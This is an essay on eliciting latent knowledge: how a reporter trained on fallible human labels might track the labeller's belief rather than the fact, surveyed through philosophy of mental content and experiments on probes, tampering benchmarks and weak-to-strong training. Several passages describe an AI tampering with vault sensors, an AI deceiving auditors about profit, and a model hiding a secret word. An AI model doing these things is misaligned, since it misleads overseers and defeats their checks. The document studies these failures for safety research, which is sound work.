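The Alignment Research Center says its human simulator is meant to stand for the limit of this process, in which AI helps people train better AI, which then helps them train still better AI. It accepts that simulating the limit might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or that the limit might answer every question correctly. Relying on either possibility would require a new argument.

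### Scenes that somebody has staged

Somebody who has just emptied the vault knows that the diamond is gone without looking at the footage. Christiano and colleagues' operator, who tampers with the camera and then supplies the label, is in this position. Let D be the operator's decision to take the diamond. The paths are

D → F → O

D → A

If the operator fills in the label from the plan, the decision causes both the label and the diamond's absence, and the absence doesn't cause the label. If the diamond slipped out of the operator's bag and stayed in the vault, the label would still be "no". A rule that accepts only causes of every label would therefore reject the fact, even though the fact matches the labels nearly every time. The operator can fix this by feeling for the diamond on the pedestal before typing. The fact then affects the label through touch, which a picture in front of the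 lens can't fool.

Suppose an operator stages 100 thefts, each with a picture that fools every observer, and enters the correct answer 99% of the time. We can add these scenes to the original thousand, in which the labeller's belief predicted 99% of the answers and the fact predicted 93%.

| Variable | Labels guessed correctly out of 1,100 |
|---|---|
| What an observer of the footage believes | 991 (90%) |
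| Whether the diamond is there | 1,030 (94%) |
| What the person who typed the label believes | 1,089 (99%) |

The fact now predicts the labels better than the observer's belief does. The two tie at 60 staged scenes, one for each of the labeller's 60 mistakes. The added labels rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but one that simulates whoever typed the label still does better than the fact. This second reporter needs a predictor that models both people and can tell which of them supplied the label. When the vault's AI steals the diamond by a plan that nobody understands, no one who could have typed the label knows what happened, so the reporter can only give a mistaken belief.

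The best-inference reporter also survives, because it doesn't need to model the operator's beliefs.

Developers could also stage the scene inside a computer simulation, set the diamond's position and read the label from the program. This removes people's beliefs from the label, so it defeats any reporter that simulates a person watching the simulated footage. The Alignment Research Center objects that nobody knows how to build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. If the predictor also learns from the real world, a reporter could translate directly in simulated scenes and simulate people in real ones. Better machine learning might produce more realistic simulators, but developers would then have to find out what is true inside a simulator that had learned its own representation of the world.

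### Thefts that the developers stipulate

A staged theft has to be one that a person can carry out. A stipulated theft doesn't, and this is the attraction of Abram Demski's contest entry, the one that looks for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter accept a supposition. Suppose the state describes an undisturbed vault. The developers have it changed so that the diamond is gone but the forecast video is exactly the same. They then show the new state to the reporter, which keeps no memory of the change, and ask where the diamond is. They know the right answer because they chose it. With Z for the stipulation, the paths are

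Z → F

Z → A

and the footage stays fixed. No amount of care in watching an unchanged video could reveal the theft. These labels therefore defeat simulators of very strong evaluators, as well as the reporter that makes the best inference from the footage, as long as those reporters use nothing else from the predictor.

The reporter that survives is the Alignment Research Center's dishonest one, which treats the change as a coded message about what to suppose. In a real theft there is no message, so it simulates an ordinary observer and reports that the diamond is safe.

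Developers could try to erase the message by adding random noise to the state. But a message repeated in many places could survive, and the noise might disturb the direct translator's answers more than the simulator's. Developers could also have one reporter make the change and another answer the questions, but this works only if the two don't use the same code.

Another difficulty is turning the sentence "the diamond is gone" into a change in the predictor's variables. If the developers could do this themselves, they would already know which variables describe the diamond. In Demski's proposal, the reporter's own answers determine the change, so the label is connected to the predictor's diamond only if the reporter already translates that sentence correctly.

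## Using normal conditions and successful action to pick out the fact

So far the causal rule has covered every label, including the wrong ones, which the belief B explains better than the fact F does. The result might change if developers left out labels made when something had gone wrong, or if they used the rule to explain why people who act on the labels get what they want, instead of explaining the labels themselves.

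### Learning periods and normal conditions

Fred Dretske held in the 1980s that a mental state acquires its meaning during a period of learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a teacher trains the learner on real dogs, in good light and without distractions, until the state has the function of responding to dogs. If a fox later triggers the state, the learner has a false belief, since foxes played no part in giving the state its function. Developers follow a similar plan when they train a reporter on easy scenes and hope its words will keep their meaning in hard ones.

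Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a fox turning up just before the training finished would have triggered the state too, so perhaps the learner had learned "dog or fox". Similarly, a convincing picture of a diamond in the vault would have got a "yes" at any time during training, even if nobody ever put one there. Replying that the teacher meant dogs doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning without intentions. Developers can appeal to their own intentions, but they could choose the same easy scenes whether they wanted "yes" to mean that the diamond is there or that a human believes it is.

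Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a dilemma. If the state has to correlate perfectly with dogs during learning, its meaning is definite, but hardly any learner qualifies, because people make mistakes in training and keep improving for decades. If a looser correlation is enough, the state correlates to some degree with many things, and we need a way to determine which one it represents. For labels, even a perfect correlation leaves this problem, because in well-chosen scenes, and barring slips, "yes" correlates perfectly with both the diamond's presence and the belief that it is there.

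Ruth Millikan defines normal conditions by history instead of by a training period. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates her view with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others of danger. The others dive for cover when they hear the splash. This response survived because diving sometimes saved a beaver from a predator, so the conditions Millikan calls Normal are those in which danger was present. These conditions need not be typical, so a splash can mean danger even if many splashes are false alarms. Millikan stresses that a thing's function depends on its history, so it can have a function it cannot currently perform.

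Suppose developers have kept their labelling arrangement because its answers helped them protect the diamond. Only the occasions when the answer was right about whether the diamond was there explain why they kept it. A "yes" given in response to a convincing picture of a diamond is therefore not Normal, however common such pictures become. This is a good reason to say that "yes" doesn't mean "a diamond or a convincing picture of one".

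Restricting the labels to normal conditions doesn't exclude the belief, though, because even an undisturbed diamond affects the label only through what the labeller believes. If we remove the 60 mistaken scenes from the original thousand, F and B agree in all 940 that remain and each predicts 99% of the answers, so they tie, as they did with flawless labels.

### Checking whether the same explanation applies

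In 2022, alignment researchers proposed a way to use trusted cases without first breaking this tie. Developers collect scenes in which they are confident that the diamond was there whenever the camera showed it. They then look for a mechanistic explanation of why the predictor forecasts a steady picture of a diamond in those scenes. The explanation has to describe the predictor's internal computation and its inputs, so "training made the forecasts match reality" wouldn't count. When the predictor forecasts the same picture in a new scene, the developers check whether the same explanation covers it, and treat the scene as suspect if it doesn't.

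For example, the picture in the trusted scenes may be steady because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber then replaces the diamond with a copy between two frames of video, the picture stays steady only because the robber built something that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation fails because the atoms have changed, even though the footage and the labeller's belief have not.

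Let f(x) be how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in scene x. For a new scene x*, the method measures how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f over the trusted scenes the usual mechanisms account for. The scene may look ordinary, because the method examines how the predictor handles it rather than whether it is unusual.

Some of the trusted scenes may contain tampering, so the method can't require an explanation to cover all of them. Suppose an undisturbed diamond accounts for 99.94% of the steady pictures, a clamp that holds it during earthquakes accounts for 0.05%, and unnoticed tampering accounts for 0.01%. If an explanation has to cover 99.98% of the pictures, it can leave out the tampering but not the clamp. The method flags a new scene when at least one good enough explanation fails to cover it, so it flags only the tampering. If an explanation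 has to cover only 99.9%, it can also leave out the clamp, and the method flags earthquakes too. Developers would have to set the threshold without knowing these percentages. They would also have to limit how explanations can be divided up, because if any scenes could be excluded, some explanation would always leave out the new one.

A critic objected that a mechanistic explanation describes circuits, not diamonds. People would explain the trusted forecasts by saying that there was a diamond, that the camera worked, and that the predictor understood both. The mechanistic explanation might describe circuits that, in these scenes, do something like tracking a lasting object. If those circuits go through the same steps when a robber has taken the diamond, the mechanistic explanation covers both the untampered and the tampered scene, while the human explanation covers only the untampered one.

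The method's defenders replied that a loose explanation covering both scenes does no harm as long as a stricter one covers the trusted scenes and fails on the tampered one. They knew of no concrete case in which the predictor knows about a theft and every adequate explanation still covers the scene, and they suspected that none exists. They thought that if every adequate explanation covers a scene, the predictor doesn't know that anything odd is happening. Another critic thought this made the proposal impossible to refute. The defenders answered that it could fail at several steps, since nobody had settled what counts as an explanation, how to find one in a large model, or how to check it against a new scene.

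The defenders had some evidence from mathematics that different mechanisms can be told apart. A simple test for prime numbers checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes for every whole number x, but so do some rare composite numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The primes and these composites pass for different reasons, and a small change to the test separates them. The defenders had found no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that a fast procedure couldn't distinguish, but that is weak evidence about a system as large as a vault predictor.

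Even if the method detects every unusual chain of causes behind the picture, it may not locate the diamond within that chain. Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted scenes, and the SmartVault then stops a robber with an ingenious trap. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the method may flag the trap just as it flags a fake. Similarly, a patient cured by a new drug is healthy for a reason that no earlier patient shares. Doctors want the patient to look healthy because the patient is healthy, but they don't mind if the cause of that health is new. They therefore have to allow new causes of the patient's health while ruling out anything new between the health and the healthy appearance, which requires them to know where health sits in the chain.

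The researchers accept that a single sensor can't supply this. They suggest adding another, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, and explaining why the plate and the camera agree. In the trusted scenes, they agree because the diamond affects both. The trap doesn't change that explanation. If a robber puts a picture in front of the camera and a weight on the plate, each reading may have a familiar explanation, but the diamond no longer explains why they agree. This is the common-cause method again, and it has the same weakness if the sensors share a source of error.

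### Why acting on an answer succeeds

Another way to favour F is to explain what happens after somebody uses the label. Suppose the owner sends a courier to the vault whenever the labeller types "yes". The courier takes whatever is on the pedestal to a buyer, who pays only if a laboratory finds that it is a diamond. Assume for now that nothing else can go wrong. In every row below, the courier has set out after a "yes".

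| Diamond | Labeller's belief | Does the sale go through? |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | yes |
| absent | present | no |
| present | absent | yes |
| absent | absent | no |

The sale depends on whether the diamond is there, not on what the labeller believes. In the thousand scenes, labellers typed "yes" about 539 times, and the diamond was there for about 485 of those. Someone who knows whether the diamond is there can predict the result of every trip. Someone who knows only what the labeller believed is right about 91% of the time, barely better than the 90% they would get by always predicting a sale. The mutual information with the result of a trip is about 0.47 bits for the fact and about 0.03 bits for the belief.

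Unlike the label, the sale depends on the fact by a path that doesn't go through the belief, because the courier must have a diamond to deliver. The belief also helps cause the sale, since it is why the courier is sent, but it makes no further difference once the courier is on the way.

However, the new path also has late variables. The laboratory's report predicts payment at least as well as the diamond does, so a rule that only selected the best predictor of payment could return the report. The developers have to require that the variable also helped cause the label, which excludes the report because it comes after the label.

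Frank Ramsey introduced the idea behind this in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. He suggested that the chicken's behaviour amounts to a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, since avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended this to all beliefs in 1990. On his account, called success semantics, a belief is true in whatever conditions guarantee that acting on it will satisfy the desire behind the action. If the owner wants to sell the diamond and acts on a belief that it is in the vault, the condition is that the diamond is in the vault.

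Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses an objection from Simon Blackburn and Robert Brandom that true beliefs don't guarantee success. You may be right that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard and still not get any, because somebody has locked it. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay answers that people often act without such a belief. If we define this belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the theory becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

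Another problem is that an action usually depends on several beliefs at once. The courier needs to be right about the buyer's address as well as about the diamond. David Papineau's solution is to compare actions that share one belief but not the others. If the owner also lends the diamond to a museum and has a jeweller recut it, each plan has its own requirements, but all of them need the diamond to be there.

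These objections are less serious for a reporter than for a general theory of meaning. A developer comparing F with B only needs to find out which of them makes a difference to success, and neither has to guarantee it. The developer also doesn't have to decide whether truth itself explains success, a question Gamester (2017) takes up in *Truth*, because the reporter only needs a particular fact. Deflationists about truth hold that each success is explained by a particular fact, and that "truth" is only a way of generalising over these explanations.

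However, the theory may not apply to labels. Nanay points out that Ramsey applied his idea only to simple beliefs and explicitly set aside beliefs that people express in words. Nanay would narrow it further, to the mental states that directly guide bodily movements. A labeller's "yes" is a word, so anyone who uses success to interpret it is following Whyte rather than Ramsey.

### What the users of a signal need

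Theories that explain mental content by biological function are called teleosemantic. Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, the animal or part of an animal that responds to it. The signal's content is the condition that explains how the consumer's response did its job when it succeeded. When a signal from part of a frog's visual system makes the frog shoot out its tongue, the response is useful because it catches food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may solve the distality problem, since neither reflected light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog. By the same reasoning, a labeller's belief about what is in the vault doesn't give the vault's owner anything to sell.

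Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls, whose truth conditions depend on what the monkeys that hear them do. For creatures with beliefs and desires, he starts with the desire. Its content is the effect that past selection or learning favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is then the condition under which actions based on it achieve that effect. For labels, this means somebody has to establish what the owner wants before working out what "yes" means.

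Nicholas Shea drops the requirement of a single consumer. In his theory, a system represents the conditions whose correlation with its internal states directly explains how it achieves certain results. Evolution, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised those results. His practical test is to strengthen a correlation and see how much more often the system succeeds.

To apply Shea's test to the thousand scenes, we can suppose that the owner succeeds by sending the courier when the diamond is there and keeping the courier at home when it isn't. The owner currently succeeds in about 931 scenes. If labellers stopped making slips, so that every answer matched their belief, the number would rise to 940. If every answer matched the diamond instead, it would rise to 1,000, so the test clearly favours F.

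But explaining success can also pick out something the user cares about more than the fact. Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf around, although the kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, while Pietroski thinks it shows that the theory is wrong. In the vault, if only getting paid had ever mattered, "yes" could come to mean "there is something here that the buyer will pay for".

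### When somebody has to judge the success

The case for F depends on the laboratory. Suppose the buyer instead looks at the stone and pays if it seems to be a diamond. A good glass copy now produces a successful sale. Let O′ be what the buyer sees, B′ what the buyer believes and S the payment. For a courier who has brought something back, the chain is

F → O′ → B′ → S

This has the same form as the label chain, so by the same inequality, B′ shares at least as much information with the payment as F does. If the buyer and the labeller mistake the same copies for diamonds, "something that people take for a diamond" explains both the answer and the payment better than the diamond does. A sensor can cause the same problem. If the owner counts a plan as successful whenever the camera shows a diamond at the end, then a plan that puts a picture of a diamond in front of the lens also counts as successful.

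Whyte faced a version of this difficulty with desires. He proposed that a basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led to it being satisfied. Suppose Prema wants real cherries but can't tell them from imitations. If she eats an imitation, her desire goes away and she returns to the same shop, so the theory implies that she wanted anything that tastes like a cherry. Whyte therefore added that what she wants must still have these effects however much her perception improves. But unlimited improvement might change what she wants, and to decide which improvements count, we seem to need to know already that she wants real cherries. Other philosophers have defended Whyte's original formula by restricting it to desires for sensations, such as a cherry-like taste. This avoids the problem because a sensation can't be fake in the same way, but it means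 that the most basic desires are for something inside the person, much as B is inside the labeller.

Natural selection doesn't have this difficulty, because a frog that eats pellets will starve whether or not anybody finds out. Developers can't rely on success in the same way, because they have to record which plans succeeded, and each record is another label. They could use the predictor to check whether the owner actually got what they wanted, but they would first have to find the variable that represents this, which is the same task they faced with the diamond.

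Successful action can still help pick out the fact when success is checked very differently from how the labeller checks. For example, a laboratory that measures how a stone bends light will catch copies that look perfect to a labeller on camera.

### Responding to the diamond by responding to the picture

Karen Neander went back to explaining representation by its causes, but kept the idea of function. She claimed that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. This alone doesn't solve the distality problem, because a visual system that responds to cows does so by responding to light reflected from them. She therefore added that if a system has the function of responding to C by responding to Q, but not of responding to Q by responding to C, the state represents C and not Q.

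This condition seems to describe labelling very well. Developers pay people to respond to the footage as a way of responding to the diamond, not the other way round. The footage and the belief are both means, so the condition favours F over O and B even when all three always agree. Restricting the labels to normal conditions could not break that tie, but this condition can because it uses a relation that the probabilities leave out.

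Martinez, in a review of Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, is less sure that Neander's theory can pick out the distant cause. At times Neander seems to identify what a toad responds to by what it can discriminate. Martinez points out that the relevant neurons carry at least as much information about the light as about the insect, by the data processing inequality, so a test of discrimination would pick out the light rather than the insect. Neander's theory is less vulnerable to this result because she uses "information" simply to mean causation. The inequality compares amounts of information, while her condition concerns which response is a means to the other.

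Neander's theory may still pick out something other than F. A frog's visual system can't detect whether an object is nutritious, so on her account the frog represents something small, dark and moving rather than food. Similarly, a labeller watching a video can't detect what a stone is made of. If we apply the theory to labels, "yes" might mean that something that looks like a diamond is in the vault. That would exclude a picture in front of the lens but allow a glass copy on the pedestal. Neander intended her theory for perception, not for words or concepts, so she could reply that labels need a different account.

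A machine would also have to find out which response is a means to which, and the developers' repairs are one source of evidence about this. If the camera shows an empty pedestal while the diamond is there, they fix the camera and leave the diamond alone. But they repair only the faults they notice, so a machine could explain every repair by what the developers came to believe.

### What later corrections aim at

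Buckner defines a representation's content by how it would probably be corrected in future, rather than by past training or evolution. The content is the property that the representation would probably come to track better through error correction, if it changes at all. On this view, a three-year-old who calls the first tiger she sees a big kitty already means cats by "kitty", because she will probably learn from such mistakes to tell cats from tigers. Since content depends on the likely direction of future learning, nobody has to say when the learning period ends.

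The learner must be able to detect its own errors. Someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers. When it does neither, they give more weight to quacking the next time, without anyone telling them that it wasn't a duck. A frog that never stops snapping at pellets lacks this ability, so Buckner doesn't credit it with a representation of flies at this level.

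A labeller is more like the child than the frog, because a labeller who learns that a robber used a picture will start looking for its edges or ask to see the pressure plate's reading. These corrections make the labeller's answers track the diamond better. On Buckner's theory, the labeller's "diamond" is therefore about the diamond even while a picture is fooling them, and F is the content of B.

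Applied to a reporter trained on labels, the same theory picks out what the labeller would say, because that is the property the reporter learns to track better. The reporter's errors are disagreements with the labeller, so if it correctly answers "no" when the labeller typed "yes" to a picture, training pushes it towards "yes". Buckner excludes this kind of supervised learning from his account, because whoever supplies the right answers is already doing what the theory is meant to explain. He accepts errors like the predictor's, which come from comparing its forecasts with the footage that arrives. Correcting them may lead the predictor to represent diamonds more accurately, but it doesn't connect any of its variables to the word "diamond".

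Developers could instead ask the machine to identify the property that the labeller's own corrections are converging on. This can differ from what the labeller will eventually say about each scene. For example, a thief might destroy all the evidence of one theft, so that no investigation ever reveals it, while labellers still get better at recognising thefts of that kind. The property would then be F, and the right answer about the undiscovered theft would be "no".

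The theory is less clear about tampering that people could never learn to detect. Buckner says that creatures that would keep making the same error forever don't have the more ambitious content. Applied strictly, this means that the labeller's word never excluded such tampering, so a "yes" would be correct even if the diamond were gone. The theory is therefore least helpful for a kind of tampering that the SmartVault's AI might find, and that the owner most needs a reporter to reveal.

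## What experiments on trained models show

A human simulator needs either a representation of what people believe or enough computing power to work it out. Language models may well have such a representation, because they learn by predicting text, and what people write depends on what they believe. Researchers have looked for it in these models and tested whether training on imperfect labels makes a model repeat the labeller's mistakes.

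### Beliefs of characters in a story

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked separately for representations of fact and belief in Mistral-7B, an open language model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They trained one set of probes to predict from this activity whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

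Whether the statement was true could be decoded from many heads. Most heads did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a small group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy, and some heads encoded both. The experiment separates F from B because the two differ whenever Noor misses the swap. The result for F is slightly ambiguous, because the pitcher ends up with the second milk in both versions, so a probe could succeed by checking whether the statement names the milk mentioned last.

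To test whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues altered the heads' activity while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Change to Mistral-7B | Right when the character saw the event | Right when the character missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| In a random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Away from "the statement is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
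| Towards "the character believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

With no change, Mistral usually gave the fact when asked about a mistaken belief, which is the opposite of the human simulator's error. The change in the last row made it much better at reporting false beliefs. The same kind of change in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. That looks more like a change in the model's default answer than an improvement in tracking beliefs. LLaMA-65B, a much larger model, still got both versions right only 51% of the time, although GPT-4 did so 97% of the time.

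In a later study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced how larger models work out such answers. They used stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They ran Llama-3-70B on pairs of these stories and copied its internal state at the end of the prompt from one run into the other.

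Suppose the answer is "coffee" in the first story, which mentions beer before coffee, and "tea" in the second story, which mentions tea first. When the researchers copied the state from the second run into the first at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was right for neither story. At those layers the state seems to contain something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model then looks up the drink. When they copied the state after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B used a similar mechanism.

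If a story says that Bob can watch Carla, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to retrieve information about what Carla did. So when a question requires Bob's belief, the model seems to assemble it from what happened and who could see it. A developer who wants to exclude the belief variable from a search may therefore have no stored variable to exclude, only a procedure that uses many of the same representations as answering a question about the facts.

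The main stories in this study distinguish knowledge from ignorance more than fact from false belief, because the correct answer is "unknown" for a character who didn't see the other container filled. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the benchmark that contains stories like Noor's, where beliefs can be false. In both studies the text states who saw what, so the models had less to infer than a vault predictor would.

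### Probes trained on correct labels

A model can therefore represent fact and belief separately, but this does not settle which of them a method trained on labels will find. The "quirky" models trained by Mallen and colleagues offer one test. These models answered correctly when the prompt named Alice but were trained to make mistakes whenever it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on twelve tasks each.

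They then trained probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts, where all the labels were right, and tested them on hard questions from Bob's. On average, a probe trained to give Bob's answers had an AUROC of 0.53 against the true answers, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions had 0.87. The best transferred probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. The model still represented the correct answer while giving Bob's, since a final-layer probe trained on true labels for Bob's prompts could recover the truth almost as well as in Alice's prompts.

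Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applying them to Alice's prompts. These probes didn't switch to the correct answers, even though the model gave correct answers there. As the theory predicts, correct labels led to a probe for the truth, while systematically wrong labels led to a probe for something else.

The experiment separates the truth from the model's output and from the opinion of whoever the prompt names, but not from Alice's opinion, because Alice is right about the hard questions too. A probe that had learned "what Alice would say" would get exactly the same score as one that had learned the truth. Nobody in this experiment is like the labeller in the SmartVault, who is reliable on easy scenes and unreliable on hard ones. Some prompts also ask "Does Bob think that...?", and for those Bob's mistaken answer is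 arguably the right one to report.

A related test needed no examples from Bob's prompts. The researchers had trained a probe on labels at each layer. They recorded how these probes usually responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the responses to a new question departed from that pattern. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The test crudely checks whether the usual explanation still applies, and it can flag a suspect answer but can't identify the right one.

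### Probes trained without labels

If the trouble comes from human labels, one might try to find the truth without them. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others introduced in 2022, turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". A probe assigns a probability to each of them, p₊ and p₋, and training minimises

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from always outputting 0.5. The hope was that few things inside a model other than its knowledge would behave like this.

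Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the condition perfectly. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for whether the question contains the word "banana" therefore satisfies the condition, and so does a probe for what a labeller believes.

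Experiments show that unsupervised probes can learn a person's opinion instead of the correct label. Researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and trained probes to detect whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts at random, the unsupervised probes were right only 50% of the time, and many had learned to detect the added word. The researchers then replaced the word with a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and told the model that Alice was an expert whom everybody copied. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments.

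Since Alice's opinion had nothing to do with the review, this separates F from a stated opinion. But the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether the "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one earlier in the prompt.

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem. The prompt gave examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always misclassified texts about companies, and then presented a new text without saying what Alice thought of it. When the new text was about a company, nearly half the probes from contrast-consistent search gave the wrong answer that Alice would probably give. The others gave the right answer, although all the probes had the same training data and objective and differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler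 unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues found a different weakness in contrast-consistent search. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, as a method without labels is supposed to allow. The method seems to have depended on someone first choosing examples they could trust.

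Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more conditions won't solve the problem, because other people's beliefs also tend to be consistent and are useful for a model to represent. For example, representing what various political groups and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

### Tampering with measurements

The benchmarks in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) most closely resemble the SmartVault. In one of them, the vault is a Python list that contains a diamond object, and short pieces of code act as the protector and the robber. The three measurements are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. In one example, other code alters the shine reading and the printed list before the robber's code removes the diamond, and a rock of equal hardness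 remains in the vault. All three measurements therefore still indicate that the diamond is there.

The training data has 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are successful fakes. The task is to give real diamonds higher scores than fakes without seeing the true answers for the untrusted examples. Four techniques did better than the simple baselines, although the paper's text and its summary table differ on how close they came to a model trained on the truth. One of the four trains a probe on examples where the measurements contradict each other. These are often failed attempts at tampering, and the probe can recognise similar signs of tampering in attempts that succeeded.

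The results were worse on the other three benchmarks. One consists of stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit and may deceive its auditors instead. Some probes trained on the trusted stories had an AUROC well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rank faked profits above real ones. The truth and the measurements both fit the labels on the trusted stories, so a probe could learn either one, and these probes learned the measurements. In another benchmark, which asks whether a program is correct given that it passes its tests, no technique closed much of the gap.

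These benchmarks separate F from O, the observation, but not from B, because nobody in them forms a belief. A method could succeed on them by learning that three readings can all be wrong at once, and still fail when a person draws the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. In the profit stories, even the "fact" is a model's judgement, because GPT-4 supplied both the auditors' findings and the true answer in reply to differently worded questions.

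### Language models that read other models

A reporter should be able to answer many questions, not just one as a probe does. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take a model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. Training these oracles on more varied tasks made them better at answering unfamiliar kinds of questions. In one demonstration, an oracle named the secret word "tree" from the internal activity of a model trained to hint at the word without saying it. Earlier that year, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had recovered a secret word from a similar model, both by examining its internal activity and by using only its output.

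Recovering a secret word shows that a method can extract information a model withholds. It doesn't test whether the method reports the facts or what labellers believe, because no labeller had a false belief about the word that the method could have reported instead.

A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), reports that an oracle can use the model's internal activity to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text alone. Such an oracle may score as well as one that reports what the model has worked out, so the scores are hard to interpret. In the vault example, the corresponding reporter would recover the footage from the predictor and, like the best-inference reporter, reason from that footage. It would therefore miss any theft the footage doesn't reveal.

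### Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

The largest body of evidence on copying comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that used a small model in place of the fallible human. The researchers trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. If the larger model learned to predict the small one, it would repeat the small model's mistakes, but if the labels only showed it which task to do, it might answer from what it already knew.

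Their measure compares the student with its supervisor and with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct answers:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In a test with images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or about 42%, whereas a perfect copy of the supervisor would have recovered none.

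The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student |
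| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training the student on the chatbot answers without labels: 10 to 20 points more |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every setting, so copying is a tendency and not a certainty. But doing better than the supervisor is compatible with a lot of copying. Suppose the supervisor is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and the ceiling is 90%. A student that gives the supervisor's answer on 95% of the questions the supervisor gets right, and on 55% of those it gets wrong, has an accuracy of

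0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.80

This student has recovered half the gap while repeating more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues therefore measured copying directly. After ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have been repeating some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers that developers wouldn't have. The fall in accuracy fits the description-length argument, in which the saving from modelling the labeller grows with the number of labels. The researchers expect that ordinary training on unlimited data would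 lead to perfect imitation.

However, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels, further reduced copying, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong.

One explanation is that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. In artificial tests, Burns and colleagues compared random mistakes with mistakes that the large model could reproduce exactly. Large models did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate, as expected from the distinction between learnable and noisy mistakes. The confidence reward could still help when the mistakes were easy to imitate.

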